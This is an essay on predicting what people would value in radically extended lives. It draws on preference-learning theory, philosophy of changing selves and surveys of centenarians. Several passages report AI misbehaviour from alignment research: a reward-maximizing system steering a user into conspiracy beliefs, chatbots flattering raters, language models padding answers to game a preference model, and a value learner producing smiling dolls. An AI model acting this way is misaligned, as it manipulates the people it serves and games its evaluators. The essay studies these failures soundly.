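# Predicting human values in lives no one has yet lived: the case of radical longevity

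## What it means to predict values beyond lived experience

Predicting someone's values means working out what they would care about in a situation they have not yet experienced. Usually other people have already experienced it. A doctor who has to guess what an unconscious patient would want can draw on earlier patients, many of whom later woke up and gave their views. But nobody has lived to 200, so there are no such people to consult about whether a healthy 200-year-old would still want what they wanted at 40, such as the same work or the same marriage. Researchers could ask 40-year-olds what they expect to want, but their answers would also be guesses.

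This question matters to both psychologists and philosophers, but much of the clearest vocabulary for it comes from machine learning, where people build programs that predict human preferences and have had to think about when those predictions become unreliable.

### Preference models and the data behind them

Value learning means inferring what people value from their choices, statements or feedback, usually so that an AI system can act on the result. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, criticized the field for lacking a satisfactory definition of human values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, offers a loose but workable one. On this account, a value is a psychological fact, much like a desire or a preference, that pairs an outcome with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it.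 People can therefore have values about things they have never thought of. De Font-Reaulx's example is a scorpion in the bedroom, which most people have a firm view about but have never had occasion to show.

A preference model is any rule, statistical or psychological, that takes a person and a situation and predicts what the person would value there. A grandmother's hunch about a birthday present counts. The version most common in machine learning is the Bradley–Terry model, which starts from comparisons: somebody looks at two options in some context and picks one. The model gives each option $y$ in context $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

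$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

Any such model is based on observations that cover only a limited range of conditions, which statisticians call the support of the data. Predicting within that range is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. A model based on a survey of people aged 20 to 95 would interpolate to predict the values of a 55-year-old but extrapolate to predict those of a 200-year-old.

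The term "out-of-distribution" is broader and describes any case unlike the conditions that produced the model's data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Any other kind of document is out-of-distribution for that program. A tool built around its users' preferences also faces out-of-distribution cases if those preferences drift over the years.

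*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of out-of-distribution cases. In the milder kind, the new cases fall within the support of the old ones, meaning that every sort of case was already represented, but the proportions differ. Suppose a model is trained on a survey of many students and a few 90-year-olds, then used in a nursing home. If no sort of case is more than, say, ten times as common in the nursing home as in the survey, the model's average error can grow at most tenfold. That guarantee disappears outside the support, because calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. Netanyahu and colleagues warn that a neural network's predictions there can be arbitrarily poor unless someone builds in further knowledge of the domain.

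As de Font-Reaulx notes, Spotify predicts fairly well whether a listener will enjoy a band they have never heard. It can do so because other listeners with overlapping tastes have heard the band. Predicting what someone would value in a 200-year life is harder because no one has lived that long, so there are no comparable data from other people.

### Why agreement on observed cases leaves the others open

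Let $V$ be everything a person values, and let $S$ be the small part of $V$ that the person has shown by acting or speaking. De Font-Reaulx points out that even if a preference model matches the person perfectly on $S$, this leaves open the value of every outcome outside $S$, and calls this difficulty the value generalization problem. If we change the model's prediction for any single outcome outside $S$, the altered model still matches the person perfectly on $S$. No further observation within $S$ can distinguish the two models, so choosing between them requires an assumption that does not come from the observations.

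A made-up example shows how quickly this bites. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that everyone dies at exactly 85, and that a survey finds people's interest in making new friends to be 100 minus their age, on some scale. One researcher concludes that interest wears out as the years pile up, and writes the rule as

interest = 100 − years lived.

A second researcher thinks that what counts is how much future a person has, and writes

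interest = 15 + years left.

In this population years left always equal 85 minus age, so the two rules give the same number for everybody, and surveying another million people would not separate them. Then take a healthy person of 200 with another 100 years to go. The first rule gives −100, which presumably means no interest whatever. The second gives 115, higher than anyone in the survey. (Real populations are less tidy than this, since some 30-year-olds are dying, and the untidiness gives researchers something to work with.)

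American courts met the same difficulty over land. An old common-law doctrine held that a landowner owned everything above the ground, to any height. A narrower rule would grant only as much of the air as the use of the land requires. Both rules favoured the landowner when the only things over a field were a neighbour's eaves or a stray telephone wire, so nobody had to choose between them until aircraft arrived. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Causby* (1946), the owners of a chicken farm near Greensboro, North Carolina, complained of military planes that came in to land 83 feet above their property. About 150 chickens had died, many by flying into the walls in fright. The Court called it a "case of first impression". It rejected the old doctrine, under which every transcontinental flight would have involved many trespasses, but still found for the farmers because flights that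 low and frequent interfered with their use of the land.

Sotala uses the airspace dispute to argue that preference rankings are not enough. Knowing that people prefer landowners to control the air above their land doesn't help once planes arrive, unless we also know why they prefer it, because the reasons can be applied to the new case. This seems right, but the judges may have simply made a new decision rather than discovered what the law had valued all along. The same doubt applies to any claim about what a 40-year-old "really" wants for the age of 200.

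More data and better statistics do not remove the difficulty. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, the ideal fit recovers their true preferences. The guarantee covers only the pairs of options that people actually compare. We can still infer something about other pairs if a chain of comparisons links the two options. For example, if people have compared A with B and B with C, the scores imply something about A and C. Pukdee and colleagues call this linking of options connectivity and show that it governs how quickly a model can learn.

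In the extreme case, the options fall into two groups with no comparisons between them. By the formula above, adding 10 to every score in one group then does not change any prediction about the observed choices. Ordinary lives and 200-year lives form two such groups, at least until somebody has lived both.

The same problem arises in ordinary cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) examined training procedures that can produce many different models, all equally accurate on held-out tests, which use cases excluded from the data used to build the model. Developers tend to treat such models as interchangeable, but the models could behave very differently when used on data from elsewhere.

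A good record of predicting values in observed lives is not enough to justify trusting predictions about life at 200. A sceptic could object that this standard would undermine every forecast, since past observations never logically settle the next one, yet people still make plans. But ordinary forecasts rely on an assumption something like "similar cases turn out similarly", which people have checked many times in the kinds of cases where they use it. There are no similar cases near age 200, so nobody can check the assumption there, and it needs a separate defence. Some predictions can still be good, since a 200-year-old would surely not want a scorpion in the bedroom, but the defence might be much weaker for predictions about marriage.

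### Radical longevity as a life regime

A life regime is a set of basic conditions a person lives under, such as how long they live, how healthy they are and how much time they can expect to have left. Radical longevity is a regime in which people live in good health well beyond 122 years, the longest verified human lifespan.

That record belongs to Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997. Verification matters because credulous reports of great age date back to Roman historians, according to *Typologies of Extreme Longevity Myths*, and demographers began to check such claims systematically only in the nineteenth century. Calment's record has been challenged but looks sound. Zak (2019), in *Evidence That Jeanne Calment Died in 1934—Not 1997*, argued that Calment's daughter had taken over her mother's identity. A French and Swiss team reexamined the documents and rejected the theory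 in *The real facts supporting Jeanne Calment as the oldest ever human*. The team also estimated that about one centenarian in ten million could reach 123, as the University of Geneva's *Jeanne Calment was indeed the oldest human being* reported.

Those odds also mean that the data becomes sparse long before it ends. When the Geneva researchers reported in 2019, they counted one other person who had reached 119 and five who had reached 117. The oldest living person as of September 2026 was Ethel Caterham of England, at 117 (Saunders, 2026, *This is the oldest person in the world alive today*). A preference model based on people past 115 would depend on a few individuals, each with a particular temperament and family.

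Caterham's life has some features of a much longer one. ABC News' *World's oldest living person celebrates 117th birthday* (2026) records that she lost her husband fifty years ago, in 1976, has outlived both her daughters and has five great-grandchildren. She still has some appetite for novelty, and reported "many firsts this year", among them stroking a llama. But unlike a healthy person of 200, she lives in a care home and cannot expect decades more.

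Several conditions would change together in such a life, and most of them have a precedent of some sort.

| Condition | In a healthy life at 200 | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Years lived | 200 | 122 at most, with very few people past 115 |
| Years left | Possibly many decades | Normal for the young, unknown among the very old |
| Health | Like that of a much younger adult today | Common at 40, rare at 100 |
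| Memory | Well over a century of adult life to remember or forget | Old people's memories across seven or eight decades |
| Generations alive at once | Seven, if each has children at 30 | Four, sometimes five |
| Careers and partnerships | Perhaps many, one after another | Second careers, remarriage |

The precedents are real evidence, but they come from different people. A 25-year-old has a long future, and a 105-year-old has a long past but usually poor health. No one has yet had a long past, a long future and good health together. Netanyahu and colleagues call a case "out-of-combination" when its parts all appear in the data but the combination does not. They show that prediction can work in such cases if the parts combine simply enough, and that without some such condition it may be as hopeless as any other extrapolation.

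A healthy 100-year-old with sixty years to go would fit that description. A 200-year-old fits it only partly, because no one in the data has lived 200 years. That gap may hardly affect predictions if values depend mainly on health and time left, but it may matter a great deal if memory fills up or if a fifth marriage differs in kind from a second.

### Why the question arises for AI

A program that picks the next song needs very little information about anyone's values. *What is narrow value learning?* says that a limited system like this works relative to some domain, which may be as small as a person's taste in food or as large as their goals in life. De Font-Reaulx adds that the domain has to grow with the system's power, because an AI system that can bring about more outcomes needs to evaluate more of them correctly, including outcomes with no precedent. A system that helped to extend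 human life, or to write pension rules for people who might live to 200, would be dealing with outcomes that its human data never covered.

A powerful system's search for plans may also lead it beyond human experience. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, notes that very capable machines are attractive because they find plans their programmers never imagined. He describes a system that has learned to value human-shaped things that look happy. In almost all human experience, human-shaped things are about two metres tall and are in fact people, so "many happy people" and "many happy-looking objects" mean the same thing in practice. Outside that experience, the way to get the highest count is to manufacture tiny smiling dolls. This is the two-researchers problem again, except that the system's own search leads it to the cases where the rules give different results.

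A milder form of this already occurs in language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Developers collect human comparisons of a model's answers, fit a preference model to them, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. The adjusted model writes answers unlike the ones people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes how the adjustment pushes the model toward answers whose scores are barely constrained by the comparison data. For instance, if raters happened to like longer answers, the preference model may reward length, and the language model then pads its answers.

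Predicting how training will change an AI system's own values is easily confused with this task, but researchers can test those predictions by experiment, and nobody can run the corresponding experiment on 200-year-old humans. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained language models on one value at a time, from a set of 49, and measured the effect on a wider set of 66. Comparing written descriptions of the values barely predicted which others would shift (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect). Their best methods, which used the models' internal activity, reached 0.45.

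Predicting what people would value at age 200 starts with choosing whose values count and from what point in their lives. One answer is coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to go by what people would want if they knew more and had reflected further. The next steps are to examine evidence from the oldest people alive, identify what causes values to change with age, build a model from those causes, and test it on cases that weren't used to build it. The last step is to decide how to act on a prediction that nobody can check, since no test can include people who are 200.

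## Choosing whose values to predict, and at what point in a life

Suppose Ruth is 60 and can expect to live another 400 years. She has made a fortune and cares a great deal about restoring peat bogs. Her lawyer offers to put the money into a trust that will spend it only on peat bogs and that nobody, including Ruth, can ever undo. Two forecasters try to predict whether Ruth would want this. One says yes, because she has talked about little except peat bogs for years. The other says no, because by age 250 she will probably care about something else and have no money to spend on it.

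Two forecasters who disagree about Ruth's values may both be right if one is predicting what she wants at 60 and the other what she will want at 250. A prediction needs a target, meaning the particular set of values it has to match. Until the forecasters agree on a target, no observation could show that either is mistaken.

At least four targets are plausible. Ruth's *present values* include her wishes for her own distant future, and they favour the trust. Her *lived values* are those she would hold once she reached 250 or 400, and they may not favour it. Her *reflective values* are what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought about them as well as anyone could. It is hard to say whether these favour the trust. A *weighted target* combines the values of all her selves, where a self is Ruth at a particular time, with the values she holds then.

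We can check a prediction about Ruth's present values by asking her. Nobody could check a prediction about the values she actually holds at 250 for almost two centuries. Nobody can ever directly check a prediction about what she would value after ideal reflection, because she will never reach that state. A weighted target also needs a set of weights, which observing Ruth can't provide.

The simplest weighting counts every year of life equally. Ruth's life will last 460 years and 400 of them lie ahead, so her future selves get 87% of the weight. For a 60-year-old who expects to die at 85, the figure is 29%. Leaving out Ruth's first 18 years, on the grounds that a young child's views shouldn't count, raises her future selves' share only to 90%. If all her selves up to 60 want the trust and all the later ones oppose it, the earlier selves have to care nearly seven times as strongly to outweigh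 the later ones when every year counts.

Counting this way has some support from *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, which defends the view that, other things being equal, a desire matters in proportion to how long it lasts. But equal weighting makes Ruth's decision depend mostly on the years people know least about.

### Advisers that can change the person they advise

An adviser may cause some of the changes that make Ruth's values hard to predict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems. The usual mathematical model of such a system is a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward, which represents how much the user likes what happened. The system looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the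 highest expected total reward. The same reward function applies at every step, so the model cannot represent users who change their minds.

Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. The probability of what comes next is now

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

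so an action $a_t$ can change the person as well as the state of the world $s_t$. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and two versions of the same person can therefore score the same event differently. When no policy comes out best for every version the person could become, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would currently hate this, and scores it at −100. But seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, it will convert him, because the total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and positive from the third onward. Over 400 years, later scores could outweigh almost any initial objection.

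Going by what Bob wanted at the start does not always solve the problem. If he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his values, the system will keep him believing in them and steer him back if he wavers. People's initial values can also lead them into lives they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike living as one. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one despite his dislike of the life.

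They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose evaluations the system tries to maximise.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's self judges that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The last self judges everything | Allows any influence that the last self approves of |
| Initial reward | The first self judges everything | Can lock in early values, or make later selves miserable |
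| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Each moment's self, provided the system leaves the natural course of the person's values alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current self, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
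| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight either give the system a reason to influence people in objectionable ways or make it impractically cautious. Under ParetoUD, for instance, a system could not help Ruth set up her trust if even one of the people she might become would rather have kept the money, and over 400 years at least one almost certainly would. Carroll and colleagues already see milder versions of the influence problem. They compare the standard training of chatbots on human ratings to final reward, and this training may encourage a chatbot to flatter its raters.

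The examples are simple and use invented numbers, so they show only that each notion can fail, not how often it would. But the difficulty remains even when Carroll and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of how people's values change, so better prediction wouldn't remove it. They also point out that the influence can look desirable with the same numbers and a different story. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, many people would approve.

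*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping group, reaches a more radical conclusion. It argues that a system with a broad remit should not treat preferences as its goal, because they change over time, differ with context and come from deeper reasons and values. It says the system should instead meet the standards of its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that stakeholders should negotiate those standards.

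This fits how a good lawyer would treat Ruth. The lawyer would ask whether she had thought about changing her mind and suggest keeping some money back, rather than just follow her instructions or try to guess her wishes at 250. But lawyers and trustees developed their standards for clients who live about 80 years. Whoever adapts those standards to 460 years will have to answer the original question of how much say the later selves get.

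### What an ideally informed self would want

People's wishes, now or later, may rest on mistakes. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) give the example of wanting to drink from a glass that seems to hold water but holds bleach. Since Henry Sidgwick in 1874, philosophers have addressed this problem by tying a person's good to what they would want if fully informed. These full-information accounts need one adjustment, because a fully informed person would already know the cinema times and have no wish to look them up, while the actual person may need to. Peter Railton (1986) therefore ties a person's good to what their informed self would want their actual self to want.

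Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, proposed something similar in 2004 as a way to choose goals for a very powerful AI system. He described humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we wish we were. "Coherent" means that the system follows the wishes people would come to agree on. A comment under Muehlhauser and Williamson's article explains how the extrapolation might work. The system builds a model that accurately predicts a person's decisions, including the decision to drink the bleach. It then separates the person's values from their beliefs and replaces the beliefs with its own better ones. When the system runs the model again, it predicts that the person will choose water.

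For Ruth, however, the missing facts include what it is like to be 300. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the approach unworkable, and Muehlhauser and Williamson explain why. Sobel holds that we can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave us unable to experience another without bias. An ideal adviser would therefore have to live each of Ruth's possible lives, forget each before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life devoted to peat bogs alongside memories of several very different lives may be nothing like living it. The adviser might go mad, or might find ordinary Ruth so limited as to judge her better off dead. The extrapolation could also start from any moment of Ruth's life, which would produce many ideal advisers and no obvious way to settle their disagreements.

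Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article, choosing a life of close attention to others over a life of indifference develops some of our sensibilities and lets others wither, whereas choosing peach ice cream over licorice leaves our tastes as they were. A judge who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they would have no character of their own on which to base a preference. Rosati also doubts that we would care what such a judge thought, since someone without empathy may be unmoved by the wishes of an empathetic adviser.

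Norlin answers that these objections apply only to an adviser who has to know everything, and that we could settle for one who knows what Ruth herself is capable of knowing. Sobel's argument depends on the assumption that the judge must never err, which the online writer Gwern rejects in *Against utilitarianism*. A reader comments on the same page that if equally well-informed versions of a person disagree about two lives, the lives may be incomparable.

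Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament. A computer would simulate how Ruth would develop from several starting points along several paths, and these versions of her would vote and trade with one another. This combines their views without putting anyone through the amnesia. No version will have lived every life, but they argue that a method for informing an AI system can tolerate mistakes that would ruin a definition of the good.

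Allowing for mistakes seems the best of these replies, but it raises the question of what the mistakes are about. Another reader's comment under Gwern's article quotes a comparison by the philosopher David Enoch. We make sure that a watch has a charged battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading made it three o'clock, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if something is good for Ruth because she wants it, we need some further reason to improve her wants before consulting them. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy 1999) defends the plainer view that well-being consists in getting what we actually desire.

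Ruth's case is also difficult in practice, because the parliament needs a simulated Ruth of 300, and building her requires the same prediction of lived values that we were trying to make. Idealising can remove factual errors from that prediction, but we still have to make the prediction.

### Experiences that change the judge

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a similar difficulty for choices ordinary people face. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, Paul means an experience that teaches people what something is like, which they could not have learned any other way, and changes their core preferences. The standard example is having a first child. Decision theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, but Paul argues that childless people cannot assign those values because they depend on what parenthood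 is like for them. Even if they could, the values might change once the child arrived.

Critics reply that we often know enough to choose rationally. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience. Looking seems rational, even though nobody can describe the experience. Others note that parents lose sleep and money, and that many childless people already know what that is like. Paul answers that people who rely on others' reports are not choosing authentically, because they are not choosing by their own sense of what the life would be like.

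Whatever its merits, the mystery-box reply doesn't help Ruth, because nobody has yet lived a radically extended life. She can only imagine one from things she knows, such as changing careers or outliving friends.

Long lives may be less of a leap than this suggests. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformations build up gradually over long periods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of love, which can transform two people even though no single step does, from the first smile to coffee to dinner. Ruth would likewise approach 300 one year at a time, and at 299 she would have an excellent idea of what being 300 is like. But this doesn't help her decide about the trust, because she has to accept or refuse it at 60 for all her later years.

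### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of a book that came out the following year, proposes that people in Ruth's position should take an average. In a later blog post, Pettigrew describes this as treating himself as a collective of selves with different values. In simplified form, the value of an option $o$ is

$$V(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i U_i(o)$$

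where $U_i(o)$ is how highly the self at time $i$ values what the option leads to, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight. If Ruth is unsure what she will value, she can average over the possibilities according to their probability.

One of Pettigrew's cases closely resembles hers. Fernando can bind himself now to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He wants to do this, but he knows that at retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself, because selves should get less weight the further their relevant values are from Fernando's present ones. If the discount depended only on distance in time, a future self who wanted the money badly enough could still outweigh the present one. When it depends on values, a future self gets less weight as his wishes become more extreme.

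Pettigrew also allows us to give less weight to selves further away in time, because they share fewer of our memories and beliefs. If weight falls by, say, 2% with each year from the present, in both directions, the share given to Ruth's future selves drops from 87% to 58%, and the last 200 years of her life together get about 1%.

Discounting makes the trust easier to justify, perhaps too easy. The reasoning about Fernando would equally justify a young miser who expects to become generous at 70 and wants to lock his money away before then. Most people would side with the miser's older, generous self. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to selves with impermissible values, but ordinary stinginess hardly counts as impermissible. Our sympathy with Fernando may therefore come partly from approving of charity, and closeness in values may explain less of it than Pettigrew thinks.

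According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul has objected that the method treats our future selves like third parties, when the difficulty was how to see them as ourselves. The method also needs a common scale for the strength of preferences at different times. Research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult, and four centuries of changing circumstances would presumably make them harder.

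### When people can choose what they will value

Ruth's values have so far changed by themselves, but people can also change their values on purpose. Pettigrew cites research showing that police training shifts recruits' values towards those that suit the job, so anyone who joins the police is to some extent choosing what to value later. Another of his characters, Giang, is serious about everything but would like to be a little less so, and could probably become so by spending more time with a friend who has the balance right.

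Equal weighting has a disturbing consequence, which Pettigrew calls the Stoic objection. Imagine an activist in an oppressive society who has one past, one present and one future self. She can reduce the oppression, an outcome all three selves would value at $n$. Or she can train herself to like things as they are, which her past and present selves value at only $m$ but her future self values at $k$. Averaging favours the training whenever $k > 3n - 2m$. If $m$ is 2 and $n$ is 6, $k$ has to exceed 14.

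In a life like Ruth's the bar is much lower. If she retrains herself at 60, then 60 years of selves value the outcome at $m$ and 400 years of selves value it at $k$. Adapting wins when $60m + 400k > 460n$, which simplifies to

$$k > n + 0.15\,(n - m)$$

With the same numbers, a score just above 6.6 is enough. The case for learning to like whatever happens gets stronger as the life ahead gets longer.

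Pettigrew again proposes giving less weight to future selves whose values are distant from the present self's. But this would also discount the lighter-hearted Giang whom the serious Giang wants to become. Beaulieu (1997), in a reply to Rosati, treats personal ideals as part of what already motivates a person. Treating ideals this way would help here, because a future self's weight could then depend more on whether the present self endorses the change and less on how large the change is.

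Biological methods would make this problem more serious, because gene editing or brain implants might give people almost any values, while company and training can change them only to a limited extent. Suppose a society could remove the human readiness to see enemies as less than human. Many people today would welcome that, and so would those who lived after the change. But a society could also make people content with permanent isolation, and they would approve of that afterwards too. We can't use lived values to tell the two cases apart, because the altered people would be satisfied in both.

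Present values can distinguish them, but relying on those values would give a veto to a generation with no experience of long lives. A compromise would penalise changes according to their distance from present values, though somebody would have to decide how to measure that distance and how large to make the penalty. Ruth might also change so much that she is no longer the same person, a worry that Bernard Williams raised about very long lives in general.

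Prediction also becomes harder, because a forecast of what Ruth will value at 300 is partly a forecast of what she will decide to value, and she may read the forecast before she decides.

### Matching the target to the decision

The case for using Ruth's present values is strongest when someone needs her permission. If a clinic offers to alter her dispositions, her approval afterwards cannot replace her consent beforehand, because the treatment may have caused her to approve. Her present values also suit choices whose effects will come within a few years, before she has changed much.

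Lived values are the better target for arrangements that only an older Ruth will have to live with, such as where she lives at 250. In Pettigrew's example, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month in return for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is 90. He would love the trip now but probably won't then, so the £50 looks wasted. People often misjudge their own future feelings, so another person or a system might forecast Ruth's lived values better than she can. That forecaster should not also be able to change her until she fits the forecast.

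Reflective values are most useful where a wish depends on an identifiable error. If Ruth believed that peat bogs prevented earthquakes, her lawyer should tell her. Imagining what an ideally wise Ruth would want is harder to defend when the actual Ruth can decide for herself. This kind of idealization has more appeal for rules that will govern people nobody can yet consult, such as pension law for those who might live to 200.

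Weighting suits decisions that some selves pay for and others live with, such as the trust. Ruth could put only part of her fortune into it. Suppose that her selves up to 60 care only about peat bogs, that the later ones care equally strongly about other things, and that each extra pound matters less the more money a purpose already has (specifically, that value is logarithmic). The best split then gives each group a share of the fortune equal to its share of the weight. Weighting each year equally puts 13% of the fortune into the trust, while the 2% discount puts in 42%. More than a quarter of Ruth's fortune therefore depends on the choice of weights, unless her lawyer can draw up a trust she can revoke.

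## Gathering evidence from the oldest people alive

Ruth's lawyer can't consult anyone who has lived to 250. The nearest substitutes are people of about 100, and researchers in several countries have asked them what they want and how they rate their lives. Most of these studies are small, and very few participants are older than 105.

### Whether people of 100 want to go on living

The most direct evidence comes from *To Live or Die* (Araújo, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021), which analysed interviews with 121 centenarians in Portugal. Their average age was 101, and 102 were women. Interviewers asked what age they hoped to reach and whether they longed for death. Two researchers sorted the answers independently, then compared their results. Of the centenarians, 38 (31.4%) wanted to live longer, 37 (30.6%) did not, and 46 (38%) took no clear position.

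People in all three groups mentioned God. Some asked God for more time, and others asked God to take them. One called a long life God's punishment. Of the 46 who took no position, 38 said in one way or another that the matter was for God to decide. That might reflect acceptance, reluctance to wish for death aloud, or no wish at all. A preference model that has to answer "yes" or "no" would output an unsupported answer for more than a third of the sample.

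Apart from mentioning God, the people who wanted to live longer mostly talked about their families, such as a grandson's graduation. Three set conditions, such as not becoming a burden, and three simply enjoyed living, including one who was looking forward to the spring weather. Those who did not want to live longer gave more varied reasons. Some described tedium, with time passing slowly and every day alike. Six felt useless, five had lost any sense of meaning, and five felt lonely or cut off, including one who went out for coffee and no longer recognised anybody. Dependency, suffering and being a burden came up only three times each. These counts are rough, because Araújo and colleagues' table lists ten mentions of family and nine of tedium, while their text gives fourteen of each.

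The three groups also differed in pain (p = 0.040) and in having a friend to confide in (p = 0.015), but the evidence for both differences is weak. Araújo and colleagues made 21 comparisons of this kind, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would look significant by chance. Half of those who did not want to live longer were in pain often or always, against 23% of those who did. Among the 71 people who answered a question about friends, 88% of those who did not want to live longer had no friend to confide in, against 43% of those who did.

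Two results are much stronger. The first involves a "valuation of life" scale, but that scale covers hope, purpose and a sense of the future, so a link with wanting to live longer is almost guaranteed. The second involves self-rated health. Of the 50 people who rated their health good or better, 21 wanted to live longer and 9 did not; of the 20 who rated it bad, 3 did and 14 did not. The number of diagnosed illnesses made no significant difference, and those who wanted to live longer had slightly more of them (4.0 on average, against 3.3). Because all the answers come from a single point in time, wanting to live longer may also lead people to rate their health more favorably.

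### Goals and satisfaction

SWISS100, the first nationwide study of centenarians in Switzerland, includes questions about goals. *Exploring Goal Content and Orientation of Swiss Centenarians* (Hoffman, Jopp and colleagues, 2024) reports that 78 of 135 people (58%) named at least one goal, and 27 of them named three. Leisure and family made up half of the goals, followed by health and the home.

Psychologists expect very old people to aim more at keeping what they have than at gaining something new. In SWISS100, Hoffman and colleagues found that 75% of goals involved either approaching something desirable or maintaining something already there. Some people wanted to improve something, and few aimed mainly to avoid something bad. Because the 75% combines approach and maintenance, it fits the expectation but doesn't test it closely. People with more goals reported more meaning in life and greater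 well-being. The 42% who named no goal are harder to interpret, because they may have been content, seen no opportunities, or found the question difficult.

Most centenarians say they are satisfied with their lives. In *Life Satisfaction in Centenarians*, Jopp, Hoffman and colleagues (2024) report that 82.4% of 148 people in the SWISS100 study were satisfied, even though participants had six health problems on average and more than half lived in care facilities. An optimistic outlook predicted satisfaction best, followed by a sense of meaning, and health had little relation to satisfaction.

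*Physical, cognitive, social and mental health in near-centenarians and centenarians* (Jopp, Park and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study in New York, covered 119 people aged 95 to 107. About 66% were moderately to very satisfied, 25% a little satisfied and 9% not satisfied. The best predictors of satisfaction were people's own view of their health, their number of living children and their ability to manage tasks such as washing and dressing. Together these explained only 20% of the differences between people, and the study did not test optimism as a predictor.

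The highest figure comes from Ourense, the Spanish province with the largest share of centenarians. García-Vivanco, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dietary Patterns and Health Behaviours of Centenarians in Ourense (Spain)*, found that 96.2% were very or quite satisfied with their lives so far, and 82% felt they had largely achieved the important things. These were modest, such as having work and a healthy family. One woman mentioned keeping the land from lying fallow and having enough cabbage for the animals. Yet when they talked about being centenarians, they mostly spoke against living so long.

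All of these figures describe a single moment, but Arieli and Lee's *Happy and Satisfied in Very Late Life* (2022) used the US Health and Retirement Study, which interviews the same people every two years. Thirty people who lived to at least 98 had filled in the same psychological questionnaires three times between 2006 and 2016. Their average satisfaction rose from 25.6 to 27.7, while their sense of purpose fell from 32.1 to 28.7 on a scale from 7 to 42. Their optimism did not change significantly. The sample is very small, and Arieli and Lee call this part of their work exploratory.

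The trend in well-being might also change at some age, in which case a straight line fitted to all the data would mislead. In *Investigating Discontinuity of Age Relations in Cognitive Functioning, General Health Status*, Ihle, Jopp and colleagues (2016) looked for such breaks among 3,080 Swiss people aged 65 to 101, of whom 373 were 90 or older. Satisfaction was unrelated to age up to 90, then lower by 0.05 points for each further year, on a scale from −3 to +3. The break came at 80 for the number of activities people took part in and at 87 for general health.

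The evidence for the break in satisfaction is weak. Ihle and colleagues tried many possible ages and kept the one that fitted best, a procedure that can find a break in random noise. Adding the break explained only another 0.2% of the variation between people. But even a slight break matters if somebody extrapolates from it. Continuing the slope found after 90 for another 110 years would take average satisfaction from about 1.4 to about −4, below the bottom of the scale. Continuing the slope found before 90 would leave it near 1.2. Nobody in the data was older than 101, so the data support neither projection.

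### Why satisfaction, purpose and the wish to live can move apart

Several studies measured satisfaction with versions of the same five statements. Two of the statements are about a person's whole life up to now. One is "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life", and the other is about whether the person would change anything if they could live their life again. Someone who has lost all interest in next year can still agree with both.

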